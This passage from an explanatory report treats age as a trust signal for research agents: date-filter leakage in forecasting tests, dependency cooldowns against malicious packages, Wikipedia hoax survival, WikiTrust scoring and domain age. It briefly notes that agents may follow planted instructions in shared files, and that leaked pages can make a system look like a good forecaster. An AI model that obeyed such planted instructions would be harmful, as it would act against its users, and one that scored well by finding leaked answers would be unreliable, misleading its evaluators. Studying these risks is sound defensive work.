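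In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (February 2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured how well the filters work. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries through Google and DuckDuckGo, with the filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

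The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then read the pages and scored them from 0 to 4 for later information. A score of 0 meant the page had none or nothing relevant, and 4 meant it gave away the answer. Two people also scored 134 pages. The model's scores matched theirs in 76% of cases, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
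|---|---|---|
| Pages examined | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page containing major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The percentages for questions are high partly because a question counts if even one of its roughly one hundred pages is bad. An agent that read only ten of those pages would often miss the one with the answer, while a research agent that reads hundreds of pages would be much more likely to find it.

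El Lahib and colleagues also tested how much the leaked pages improved forecasts, using a measure called the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score for N forecasts is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always answering 50% gives 0.25.

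The test used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's training data ends. For each question, Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major later information or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
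| Only pages revealing the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Leaked pages more than halved the score, from 0.24 to 0.108 (the paper's abstract gives 0.10). More than 70 clean pages made almost no difference. On these questions, a test that relied on Google's filter could have made a system look like a good forecaster when it had only found the answers.

But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect on typical tests. Every question had a leaked answer, and the model received the leaked pages separately from the clean ones that would normally appear with them. The same model also judged the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

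### How later information gets past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues identify four causes but do not count how often each occurred. The simplest is that people update old pages. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google's filter returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023.

Links to other articles can also reveal later events. A search on the same question returned a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing new. But its list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023, which was enough to answer the question.

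Dates can also be wrong. One page gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Forecasting systems that check each page's stated date after the search would have accepted it.

The remaining cause is informative silence, where a page reveals the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filter let through a CNN timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war. The cut-off was October 2021 and the page's address contains the date June 2025, so the page was also misdated.

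A timeline that omits a war is harmless to a research agent that should use only human-written text, and the agent can remove lists of related articles by extracting the main text. Updates and false dates are the more serious causes because either can bring in machine-written passages under an old date.

Pages were more likely to contain information from after the cut-off when the cut-off was older. With Google, 46% of pages did when the cut-off was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 35% for 2023 and 27% for 2025. DuckDuckGo's figures were similar. El Lahib and colleagues explain that people have had more time to update pages from before an older cut-off.

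Time does not explain the whole pattern. If every page had the same constant chance of an update each year, the share should have been much lower for 2025, when the cut-offs were at most about a year old, and higher for 2021 than for 2022. The figures better fit a mix of pages that editors update constantly and pages they never update again. Differences between the years' questions may also have contributed.

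The 2022 figure is closest to Slop Evader's cut-off, and it suggests that nearly half the pages from such a search could contain later material. The share is probably lower for most subjects, since forecasting questions tend to be about current affairs, where people update pages often. Much of the later material may also be human-written.

### Frozen snapshots and live search

Date filters also exclude pages they should admit. *ForecastGym*, a test for forecasting agents, describes both errors with a comparison of two searches. Let W(t) be the web as it stood at time t, and S(Q, W) the results of a set of queries Q on that web. A researcher who searches at a later time T and applies a date filter gets

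the pages in S(Q, W(T)) whose date is no later than t.

What the researcher wants is

S(Q, W(t)).

As *ForecastGym* (2026) points out, the filtered search loses any page without a date, even if it existed at time t. It also keeps a sports match preview that someone later rewrote to include the result. ForecastGym avoids both errors by running the searches at time t and saving the results, so it doesn't rely on page dates.

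As a compromise, FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, saves pages before the outcome of a question is known. When it later tests a system, it ranks pages with live Google search but returns only the saved copies. The copies contain no later edits, but their order can still reveal something about the outcome. If an obscure candidate wins an election, for example, early articles about her may rise in the rankings afterwards. Saving the search results along with the pages, as ForecastGym does, prevents this.

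Search results that nobody saved in 2022 can't be recovered now. To search only the web from before ChatGPT, an agent would need copies of pages from that time, such as Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, and a search engine that ranks them without using later information.

A snapshot also preserves mistakes that people have since corrected. In Pant's example, a copy saved on the first day would give the attendance as 300, without the later correction to 30. A forecasting test should exclude later corrections, but a research agent needs them. The agent could use the old copy as evidence of human authorship and then check the live page for corrections.

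### Combining several filters

Live search can be made considerably safer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent with four layers of protection. The agent first applies the date filter of the search engine Brave. Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap language model, then reads the results and removes those that contain later information, whatever their stated date. The cut-off also applies to the agent's other tools, so it can get share prices only up to that day and must use an old version of a Wikipedia page. Finally, the system blocks web addresses that appear in the question or its rules and might show the outcome.

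To check the first two layers, Murphy had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, examine 2,272 search results. It flagged 341 (15%) as containing later information even though they had passed Brave's date filter. Gemini had removed 320 of these, leaving 21, or about 1.5% of the results the agent saw. Those 21 affected 14 of the 76 questions where the agent had searched the web.

Gemini also removed 30% of the results that Grok labeled clean (577 results). For example, it rejected a page about typical June weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025. Grok made mistakes too, so these percentages are approximate.

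This check is less useful for finding text from before ChatGPT, because it looks for later events and does not test who wrote the page. A machine-written guide to pruning roses may mention no events, so the check would miss a false date of 2015. An agent could instead read only archived copies made before 30 November 2022. This would exclude later edits and most false dates, but also every page the archive had not saved by then. El Lahib and colleagues suggest testing retrieval from the Wayback Machine but did not do so.

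## Waiting periods for new software packages

Since 2025, many software developers have adopted waiting periods to protect themselves from malicious updates. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether such a rule works, because researchers can often tell when an attacker published a malicious version and when someone removed it.

### How a malicious update spreads

Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people wrote and published. Programmers download them from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages often depend on other packages, so one application can contain hundreds that its developers have never read.

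Many projects also update their packages automatically. A project can set its installer to accept any later version that is supposed to be compatible, and tools such as GitHub's Dependabot look for new versions and propose them. *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), from the monitoring company Datadog, reports that half of the organisations the company examined used at least one package within a day of its release.

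An attacker can take over the account of someone who maintains a popular package, or steal the secret token that lets a program upload new versions. The attacker then publishes a version with malicious code, and automatic updates add it to other projects before their developers have looked at it.

The attack on axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, followed this pattern. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how an attacker published two malicious versions from the lead maintainer's account on 31 March 2026. The attacker released them on the newer and older branches of axios within 39 minutes, and hid the malware in a second package added as a dependency, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*. The security firm Socket flagged the attack about six minutes after publication, according to a blog post by Heffner, but the versions stayed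 available for about three hours. Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million every three hours, though many of the downloads during the attack would have been of older, safe versions.

### The evidence for waiting

The remedy is to refuse any version that has been public for less than a set time, often seven days. Developers call this a dependency cooldown. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) gives the example of a project that has a five-week-old version of the LiteLLM package. There are two newer versions, a safe one from three weeks ago and a malicious one from yesterday. An ordinary update would install yesterday's version, while an update with a one-week wait would install the one from three weeks ago.

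The software engineer William Woodruff argued for this rule in November 2025 by examining ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Eight of them were discovered less than a week after they began, as Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. In *on dependency cooldowns*, the critic insanitybit (2025) quotes Woodruff as saying that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one.

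The attack on xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, would have outlasted even a 14-day waiting period. The attacker had spent years becoming a trusted maintainer instead of stealing an account, so there was no account owner to notice a theft. The malicious code circulated for five weeks, until a user investigated why remote logins had become slow.

The other long attack hit the software company Kong. On 24 December 2024 an attacker replaced the public copy of one of its programs with a version that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Four users reported unusually high processor load on 29 December, but Kong did not confirm the problem and remove the copy until 2 January, nine days after the attack began. The holidays probably slowed Kong's response, but Kong says the quiet period also helped limit the damage to 202 downloads.

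Ten well-known attacks are a small sample. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026, all involving stolen accounts or tokens. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted longer than 2.5 days. A strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have blocked all but one, which has no known removal time. Several releases came from the same incident, but the result is similar when counted by incident, with a one-day wait completely blocking ten of the 12.

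If the removal rate had been constant, a median of 3.1 hours would leave fewer than 1% of malicious releases online after a day. In fact about 12% remained, so some attacks were harder to catch than others, as with the false claims in the first section. If registries hardly ever remove genuine releases, surviving one day multiplies the odds that a release is safe by about eight (41 divided by 5). At the illustrative rates used earlier for claims on the web, the same gain would take almost twelve years.

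These figures leave out undiscovered attacks, which are the most likely to outlast a waiting period. As insanitybit points out, the attacks they count also took place when few projects waited, so attackers had little reason to adapt. Later cases look similar, though. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) lists ten attacks, some of which are also on Woodruff's list, and again eight lasted less than a week. The three from 2026 lasted between 30 minutes and three hours.

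### How the tools adopted it

Lists by Andrew Nesbitt and by Willison (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, show that the main installers for JavaScript and Python packages added the waiting-period setting within about eight months.

| Date | Tool | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | pnpm and Yarn (JavaScript) | Optional waiting period |
| October 2025 | Bun (JavaScript) | Optional waiting period |
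| December 2025 | Deno (JavaScript) | Optional waiting period |
| December 2025 | uv (Python) | Accepts a number of days as well as a fixed date |
| January 2026 | pip (Python) | Accepts a fixed date only |
| February 2026 | npm (JavaScript) | Optional waiting period |
| April 2026 | pip (Python) | Accepts a number of days |
| Spring 2026 | pnpm (JavaScript) | One-day wait becomes the default |

A fixed date excludes all versions released after it, which is useful for reproducing an old installation exactly. For security, developers need to set a number of days instead, so that the cut-off moves forward with time.

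Waiting periods are older than this wave of adoption. The update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 for a different reason: authors can withdraw an npm package within 72 hours of release, which could break any project that had already updated (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

Tanaka and colleagues also measured how many projects use Dependabot's version of the setting, available since July 2025. Among 1,462 popular open-source projects with an active Dependabot configuration, 135 (9%) had set a wait by 30 April 2026, and none of the 135 had abandoned it. When projects set a general delay, they chose seven days in 64% of cases. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one, often because a tool that checks project settings had issued a warning.

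Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days after a release before proposing a version update, unless a project chooses otherwise (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The wait presumably now applies to far more than 9% of projects that use Dependabot.

### If everyone waits, who finds the attack?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that waiting periods rely on other people installing bad releases first. Those people become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", and those who wait benefit when the testers get hacked. If everyone waited seven days, attackers might go undiscovered for seven days longer.

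Woodruff replies that the people who wait depend mainly on security companies, which scan new releases immediately because they profit from finding malware first. Some users will also want the newest version no matter what. And a maintainer may notice an unexpected release from their own account even if nobody has installed it.

There is good evidence that scanners can do much of the work of detecting malicious packages. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), researchers ran an automatic scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised only about two false alarms a day.

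But scanners also miss some malicious packages. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that a new detector, used on PyPI for three months, found 219 malicious packages that were missing from two major vulnerability databases. People or automated systems had downloaded them 39,420 times. In both of Woodruff's longer cases, users noticed the symptoms while running the software. If everyone waited, the discovery of attacks that scanners recognise would therefore probably not be delayed much, but the discovery of other attacks could be.

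The xz case also shows how some people can benefit by waiting longer than others do. A user running a test version of the Linux distribution Debian found the attack. One participant in a discussion of Woodruff's post argued that the slower release schedules of distributions such as Ubuntu had kept the malicious code from spreading further.

Paterson would prefer the registry to delay each release for everyone. During the wait, scanners and volunteers could examine it, and the registry could notify the package's maintainers so they could spot any release they had not made. Debian already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they move from its "unstable" collection to "testing". Woodruff agrees that such a delay would be better, but thinks it would be hard to introduce now that programmers expect instant distribution.

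### Urgent fixes and slow attacks

A waiting period also delays security fixes. This can be dangerous because attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong with the old version, then attack anyone who has not updated. Dependabot therefore lets security updates through immediately.

The commenter insanitybit suggests that an attacker could abuse this exemption by planting malware in a new version and reporting a vulnerability in the previous one, so that tools rush to install the malicious "fix". In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, the discussion of his post, Woodruff (writing as yossarian) replies that a maintainer has to approve a security notice on GitHub. This hinders an attacker who has only a stolen publishing token, but not one who controls the maintainer's whole account.

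Exempting whole packages is another risk. Santos-Grueiro studied a related pnpm setting, which refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones. The setting blocked a genuine version of axios, 0.30.3. A project that responded by exempting all versions of axios would also have allowed the attacker's version, 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro recommends exempting only the exact version that someone has reviewed, but found 290 projects that exempted whole packages.

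Some malicious packages stay available for longer than any practical waiting period. One that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times, according to *CHASE* (2026). Datadog expects patient attackers to write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period is over. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls time "a pretty weak proxy" for trust and recommends inspecting each release instead. Sonatype sells a product that inspects releases, but the PyPI package supports its point.

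Attackers can also tamper with existing versions instead of publishing new ones. Schneider explains that in the Trivy attack of 2026, they redirected existing version labels to malicious code. Projects that requested a version they already trusted received the malicious code instead, and a rule based only on the version's age would have allowed it.

Waiting is least useful against accidental flaws. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured the time from the first release of a vulnerable npm package to public disclosure of the flaw. The median was about 71 months, compared with the 3.1 hours that Santos-Grueiro's malicious releases stayed online. Almost none of these flaws would come to light during a seven-day wait.

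### Do web pages meet the same conditions?

Waiting works against stolen-account attacks because the registry records a trustworthy publication time, independent checkers start checking new releases immediately, the registry can quickly withdraw a bad release, and the delay usually does little harm. Most web pages fail at least two of these conditions.

A package registry records when it receives each version, so the author can't easily backdate it. Dependabot uses a less reliable date for GitHub Actions, which are scripts that automate work on code. It counts the wait from the date the author saved the code, so Nesbitt notes that a version saved 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait. On the web, a research agent would have to count from the date of the first independent copy of the current text. An operator with its own search index could do this.

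**Independent checkers.** Malware has to do something that scanners can look for, such as read a password file or contact an unfamiliar server. A false sentence has no comparable sign. The PyPI scanner raised about two false alarms for every 2,500 packages, while Zhang and Stadie's news filter discarded about a third of the genuine passages. Nobody has a financial reason to check most pages within hours, either. Wikipedia is an important exception because its editors review changes. A factual error on an ordinary page is more like the accidental programming flaws that take years to find.

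When npm removes a version, new installations from the registry stop at once. Copies can survive elsewhere, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirror sites that duplicate PyPI. The web has no central registry, and the owner of a hostile page has no reason to take it down. Newspapers publish corrections and scientific journals retract papers, but other sites may keep repeating the original claim.

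A programmer who waits to install a new version of a package can usually keep using the previous one. Similarly, an agent that needs a mathematical proof or the history of a treaty can usually use older sources. But no older source has yesterday's election result, so the right waiting period depends on how quickly the subject changes.

An agent also needs a rule for when every source is too new. By default, pnpm installs a version less than a day old if no older one fits the request, but it refuses to if the user has set the waiting period explicitly. An agent that followed pnpm's default would accept a planted page on any topic too new to have older ones.

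A waiting period is more promising for a controlled collection of text. Paterson is building one called Soapstones, where AI agents leave instructions for other agents on tasks such as looking up exchange rates. He argues that these files need the same protection as software, since an agent may follow any instructions in them. Each upload waits while moderators look for attacks and the agent's owner checks for secrets such as passwords. Soapstones can also record when each file arrived and withhold unsafe files from other agents.

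## Wikipedia text and hoaxes that survive

Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles and records the time of each edit, so researchers can measure how long ordinary statements last and how long editors take to catch false ones. Both kinds of statement show the Lindy effect, so survival is a weaker sign of truth than it seems.

### How long ordinary text lasts

*Not All Memories Age the Same* followed 11,157 facts through the histories of 107 Wikipedia articles on subjects from DNA to Bitcoin. It sampled 50 versions of each article and extracted opening sentences, section summaries, categories and infobox entries. It counted a fact as replaced when a later version gave a clearly different value. Editors had replaced 68% of the facts by the end of the record, and the median lifetime was 99 days.

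An algorithm sorted the facts into groups, mainly by how often and how much they changed. The study then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard formula for lifetimes, to each group. The share of facts still in place at age t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^κ).

The scale τ is the age at which 37% remain. The shape κ determines how the hazard rate changes with age:

h(t) = (κ/τ) × (t/τ)^(κ − 1).

The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, rises with age if κ is above 1, and falls with age if κ is below 1. It rose for chemotherapy drugs in the study's second dataset, which contains simulated patient records (κ = 1.48), because courses of treatment end on schedule. All six Wikipedia groups with enough changes to fit a curve had κ values far below 1. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted curves.

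| Kind of text | Shape κ | Scale τ in days | Replaced in first 30 days | Replaced in the 30 days after surviving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly volatile content | 0.167 | 12,059 | 31% | 0.7% |
| Moderately volatile content | 0.233 | 1,467 | 33% | 1.3% |
| Reference material | 0.254 | 2,553 | 28% | 1.2% |
| Slow-changing content | 0.262 | 3,393 | 25% | 1.2% |
| Main article content | 0.329 | 589 | 31% | 2.2% |
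| Opening sentences | 0.353 | 181 | 41% | 3.6% |

About 28% of reference material, such as lists of further reading, is gone within 30 days, since e^(−(30/2,553)^0.254) is 0.724. The curve leaves 54.3% after 365 days and 53.7% after 395, so those 30 days remove only 1.2% of what had lasted the year. After ten years, a further 30 days would remove about 0.2% of what was left.

A different formula, the log-normal curve, fitted every group better. Its hazard rate rises to an early peak and then falls, so both formulas give a falling hazard rate for older text. This is only weak evidence that the true rate falls, though, because a log-normal curve's hazard rate always falls eventually.

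The study suggests that surviving facts are the ones editors have repeatedly validated, but Ord's mixture argument explains the same curves without any validation. If a group contains facts from both busy and neglected articles, the facts in busy articles are replaced early, and most of the old facts left are ones that nobody was likely to change. The curves also measure replacement rather than correction, so a false sentence that nobody edits can outlast a true one that an editor rewords.

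Using the curves did little to improve search in the study's own test, which used artificial data and asked a system to find facts that were still current. Ignoring age scored 0.274 on a measure of ranking quality. Applying a single rate of decay to every fact scored only 0.015, because it lowered the ranking of permanent facts as they aged and didn't lower stale ones enough. Separate curves for each kind of fact, adjusted for setting and subject, scored 0.260, which was far better than the single rate but no better than ignoring age.

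### How long hoaxes last

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles about invented people, things or events on the English Wikipedia. Since November 2007, trusted editors have checked new articles, usually within an hour of creation, in a process called patrol. Anyone who suspects a hoax can flag it, and editors then discuss whether to delete it. Kumar and colleagues measured the time from patrol to flagging.

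Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour and 92% within a day, but 4% lasted more than a month and 1% more than a year. Most malicious software packages are also withdrawn quickly, though a similar minority gets past the first checks.

A new hoax had about a 1% chance of lasting a year. Once it had survived a day, it had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. These chances kept rising with age, so an old hoax was less likely to be discovered than a new one, just as old reference material was less likely to be replaced.

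Survival can still count in an article's favour, because most hoaxes disappear. If editors keep every genuine article, then by the odds formula from the first section, surviving to a given age multiplies the odds that an article is genuine by one divided by the share of hoaxes that survive that long. But the study could include only hoaxes that someone eventually caught, so the last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that editors never catch 5% of hoaxes.

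| Time since patrol | Caught hoaxes not yet flagged | Factor if editors eventually catch every hoax | Factor if they never catch 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10% | 10 | 6.9 |
| One day | 8% | 13 | 7.9 |
| One week | 6% | 17 | 9.3 |
| One month | 4% | 25 | 11 |
| One year | 1% | 100 | 17 |

If 5% of hoaxes are never caught, the factor cannot exceed 20 however long an agent waits, and waiting one hour already provides about a third of that. The true share is unknown, but it was not zero when Kumar and colleagues began running a detection program over Wikipedia's history, because the program found previously undiscovered hoaxes.

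Wikipedia editors gave "good article" status to an elaborate hoax about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", which kept that status for about five years until it was exposed in 2012. An invented Aboriginal god called "Jar'Edo Wens" appeared in at least one non-fiction book before someone exposed the Wikipedia article about it in 2015. An agent that found the god in both the article and the book might have counted the book as independent confirmation.

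Readers do not reliably catch hoaxes either. Of the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, 375 collected more than 1,000 page views and 24 collected more than 10,000. Some of those views came from automated programs, but many readers evidently saw a false article and left it alone. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, people who saw a hoax beside a genuine article and could not look anything up identified the hoax only 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

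A program scored 86% on the same pairs, partly because it could use information the readers did not see, such as the history of the account that created each article. Accounts less than an hour old created about 3% of genuine articles, 25% of successful hoaxes and 60% of hoaxes that editors caught on patrol. Successful hoaxes were those that lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.

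Hoaxers may also have made their claims look older than they were. When a successful hoax was created, another Wikipedia article sometimes already mentioned its subject. In 24% of those cases the mention was less than an hour old, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Users who had not logged in wrote 45% of the first mentions of hoax subjects, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers, adding mentions to prepare for their own articles.

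### Old hoaxes that nobody edits

In *HOAXPEDIA*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) studied what happens to a hoax between its creation and exposure. They compared the edit histories of 164 hoaxes with those of genuine articles on similar subjects. They divided each history into four equal periods and used a statistical method to identify bursts of editing. The table gives their score for how often the bursts fell in each period.

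| Period of the article's history | Hoaxes | Genuine articles |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Second quarter | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Third quarter | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Last quarter | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke attribute the early burst of edits on hoaxes to patrol and the late one to the deletion discussion. In between, editors mostly left the hoaxes alone. An agent could see this quiet period while the hoax was still live, which makes it more useful than the late burst, which is no use as a warning because it begins after someone has become suspicious.

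They also trained a program to recognise hoaxes from the calendar months in which people edited them. It scored 0.88 out of 1 when there were two genuine articles for every hoax. However, an article's edit history ends when the article is deleted, so the program may have learned partly to recognise deleted articles, which would not help it detect a hoax that is still online.

### Counting scrutiny instead of days

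If old hoaxes survive because few people work on them, an agent should count how often competent people have worked on a text and left it in place. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built a system like this for Wikipedia, called WikiTrust, between 2007 and 2010. It first gives each author a reputation, then uses those reputations to calculate how much to trust each word.

"If your contribution lasts, you gain reputation," one of its designers, Luca de Alfaro, told UC Santa Cruz's news service. Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues (2010), in *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration*, explain how the system measures lasting. Let a be the version before an edit, b the version after it, and c a later version by someone else. The distance d between two versions counts one for each word added or deleted and a half for each word replaced. The quality of the edit is

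q = (d(a, c) − d(b, c)) / d(a, b).

Suppose Ada adds 20 words. If the next author keeps them all, q is (20 − 0)/20, or 1. If he deletes them, q is (0 − 20)/20, or −1. If he replaces them with 20 others, q is (20 − 10)/20, or 0.5, so Ada gets some credit for text that someone else improved. Her reputation changes in proportion to the quality and size of her edit, and to the logarithm of the later author's reputation. The logarithm gives experienced authors more influence than newcomers without letting them decide everything. New accounts start near zero because otherwise a vandal could escape a bad record by opening another account.

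Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues (2008), in *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content*, describe the second part. Both reputation and trust run from 0 to 9. When an author with reputation r edits an article, the program makes three main changes:

1. It gives each new word a trust of 0.4r.
2. It lowers the trust of words on either side of a cut or a move to about the level of new text, since deleting a phrase can change the meaning of what remains. The effect fades within a few words.
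3. It raises any word whose trust t is below r to t + 0.2(r − t), on the assumption that the author has read the word and accepted it. Words at r or above stay where they are.

When an anonymous visitor with a reputation of zero adds a sentence, the sentence starts with a trust of zero. If an editor with a reputation of 9 then changes a different paragraph and leaves the sentence alone, its trust rises to 1.8. A second such editor raises it to 3.2 and a third to 4.4. After ten, it reaches 8.0. Edits by other anonymous visitors add nothing, and the sentence would still have a trust of zero if nobody edited the article for a decade.

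The program also keeps a record of deleted text, so if a vandal blanks a page and someone restores it, the words regain nearly all their former trust.

### How well it predicted deletion

Adler and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 randomly chosen English articles with at least 200 versions each. Words in the lower half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of what editors deleted from one version to the next. A word in that half had a 33% chance of being deleted in the next version, compared with 1.9% for all text. In the bottom fifth of the scale, the chance was 62%. Words with the highest trust lasted on average 4.5 times as long as words with no trust.

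A simplified version of the program gave every author the same top reputation and all new text an initial trust of zero, so it in effect counted how many versions a word had survived. With a warning threshold of 4 out of 9, it caught slightly more of the deleted text than the full system, 72.5% compared with 66%. But it gave many more false alarms, since only 17.5% of the text it flagged disappeared in the next version, compared with 33% for the full system. Counting versions therefore provides much of the useful information, and adding author reputation roughly halves the number of warnings needed for each deletion.

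Adler and colleagues did not test age in days. They argue that no single rate of growth in trust over time would suit every article. With a fast rate, text on neglected pages would gain trust without anyone checking it, while with a slow rate, text on busy pages would never gain much, even after hundreds of edits. The hoaxes support the first point, since their pages saw little editing.

Wikipedia used account age as a trust signal by letting only accounts registered for some time edit certain controversial pages. Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, could not get registration dates, so they compared their reputation scores with each author's edit count instead. Their scores predicted short-lived contributions slightly better than edit counts did.

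These tests measure whether text lasts. Adler and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, because truth is harder to define and takes a lot of work to check. The choice matters most for false text that survives. Adler and de Alfaro wrote that when a contribution has survived for a long time, its quality is "essentially proven", since every later editor has implicitly voted for it. But someone who fixes a comma or adds a category may not have checked any facts. The Bicholim article presumably received many such edits before it reached "good article" status, so WikiTrust might well have given it high trust. The system would probably have done better with an obscure hoax that a new account created and nobody edited. Nobody appears to have tested WikiTrust on the known hoaxes.

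### How people could game it

An author could easily inflate a score that only counted page versions by inserting a false sentence and then making trivial edits elsewhere on the page, perhaps from several accounts. The first version of the trust program was open to a milder form of this attack, because an author with a high reputation could raise the trust of their own text almost to r by editing repeatedly.

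The designers responded by recording, for each word, the last three people who raised its trust. None of them can raise it again until enough others have done so. Creating extra accounts helps little, because an account can raise a word's trust only up to the account's own reputation, and new accounts have almost none.

The reputation scores also needed protection. Under the original rules, someone could vandalise a page from a throwaway account, undo the damage from their main account, and gain reputation for the repair. In *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (2008), Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye present rules that stop a group of accounts from raising the highest reputation among them without doing useful work. In the later system, an edit earns credit only if an author with a higher reputation keeps it or if nobody reverses it for a few days. Like the waiting period for software packages,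 the second condition depends on somebody checking during the wait. Adler and colleagues note that it works only if editors patrol new edits every few days and no part of the site escapes public view.

These rules do not stop an attacker who does useful work first. Text from an author with the top reputation starts with a trust of about 5.5, before anyone else has looked at it. The attacker who spent years becoming a maintainer of xz would have qualified. The system depends on reputation taking effort to earn, which was a safer assumption in 2008 than it is now that people can use a language model to correct spelling and add references with very little effort.

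A research agent could still use the principle when it reads Wikipedia. For an important claim, it could find the version in which the claim first appeared, then count how many established editors have since changed the same section and kept the claim. A claim that survived thirty substantial edits in six months would deserve more trust than one that survived two minor edits in ten years. Tracking the text takes little time. In 2008 the trust program processed about 15 versions a second on an ordinary processor, so an article with 500 versions took about half a minute. The full method also needs reputations calculated from edits across Wikipedia, but an agent could substitute a rough check of each editor's record. It could do neither on most other websites, because their owners publish only the current version and do not record who checked it.

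## Old websites carrying new content

Most websites don't publish a record of their edits, so a research agent that uses age as a sign of trust may rely on the age of the whole site. It can look up when the domain (the main part of a web address, such as nvidia.com) was registered, or when the site was first crawled. Both dates are hard for the site's owner to change, but they are the same for every page on the site, whether it was published in 1999 or this morning.

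### The case for distrusting new sites

Criminals register huge numbers of new domains because they need a steady supply of cheap, disposable ones. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, by the consulting firm Interisle, covers the nearly 85 million new domains of 2025 with generic endings such as .com and .org. By mid-May 2026, 8.5 million of them (10%) were on blocklists of addresses linked to malicious activity. Interisle estimates that criminals bought 16.8 million (20%), after allowing for domains added to blocklists later and related domains that the blocklists miss.

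An agent could avoid most of these domains by ignoring any site less than a year old, but it would also lose about four legitimate domains for every malicious one, by Interisle's estimate. Checking the blocklists first would exclude far fewer legitimate domains. It would remove about half of the malicious ones, and those left would make up about 11% of the remaining domains. The seller is also a useful signal, since five companies sold half of the blocklisted domains.

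These figures do not cover older domains, so they can't show how much safer an old domain is. They also measure only crimes, such as phishing, in which a site imitates a bank or an employer to steal passwords. False articles are a bigger risk to research agents, but they are usually legal, so the figures mostly leave them out.

### Google's site-age field

Google has also recorded site ages to deal with spam. Internal Google documentation that leaked in May 2024 describes a field called "hostAge", which holds the earliest date Google saw any page on a host (a full site name, such as events.example.com). The stated purpose is "to sandbox fresh spam in serving time", which presumably means holding back new spam when the search engine assembles its results.

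The field counts days from the end of 2005 and sets every earlier date to zero, so it treats a site from 1996 the same as one from 2005. Reddit opened in June 2005, so it presumably has the greatest site age the field can record, even for a comment posted today.

The leak does not show how much weight hostAge carries. Mike King, an analyst who examined the documents, found no detail about Google's scoring functions, according to the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable. Google confirmed that the leak was real but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information. Rand Fishkin, who published the leak with King, pointed out that Google employees had repeatedly denied that the company considers a domain's age or holds back new sites.

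The documents show that Google stored the data, but not whether it still uses hostAge, whether the field affects honest new sites, or whether a ten-year-old site gets any advantage over a two-year-old one. They also list separate fields for a page's last significant update and the estimated date of its content, so Google did not have to treat an old site's pages as old.

### Why unreliable sites are often old

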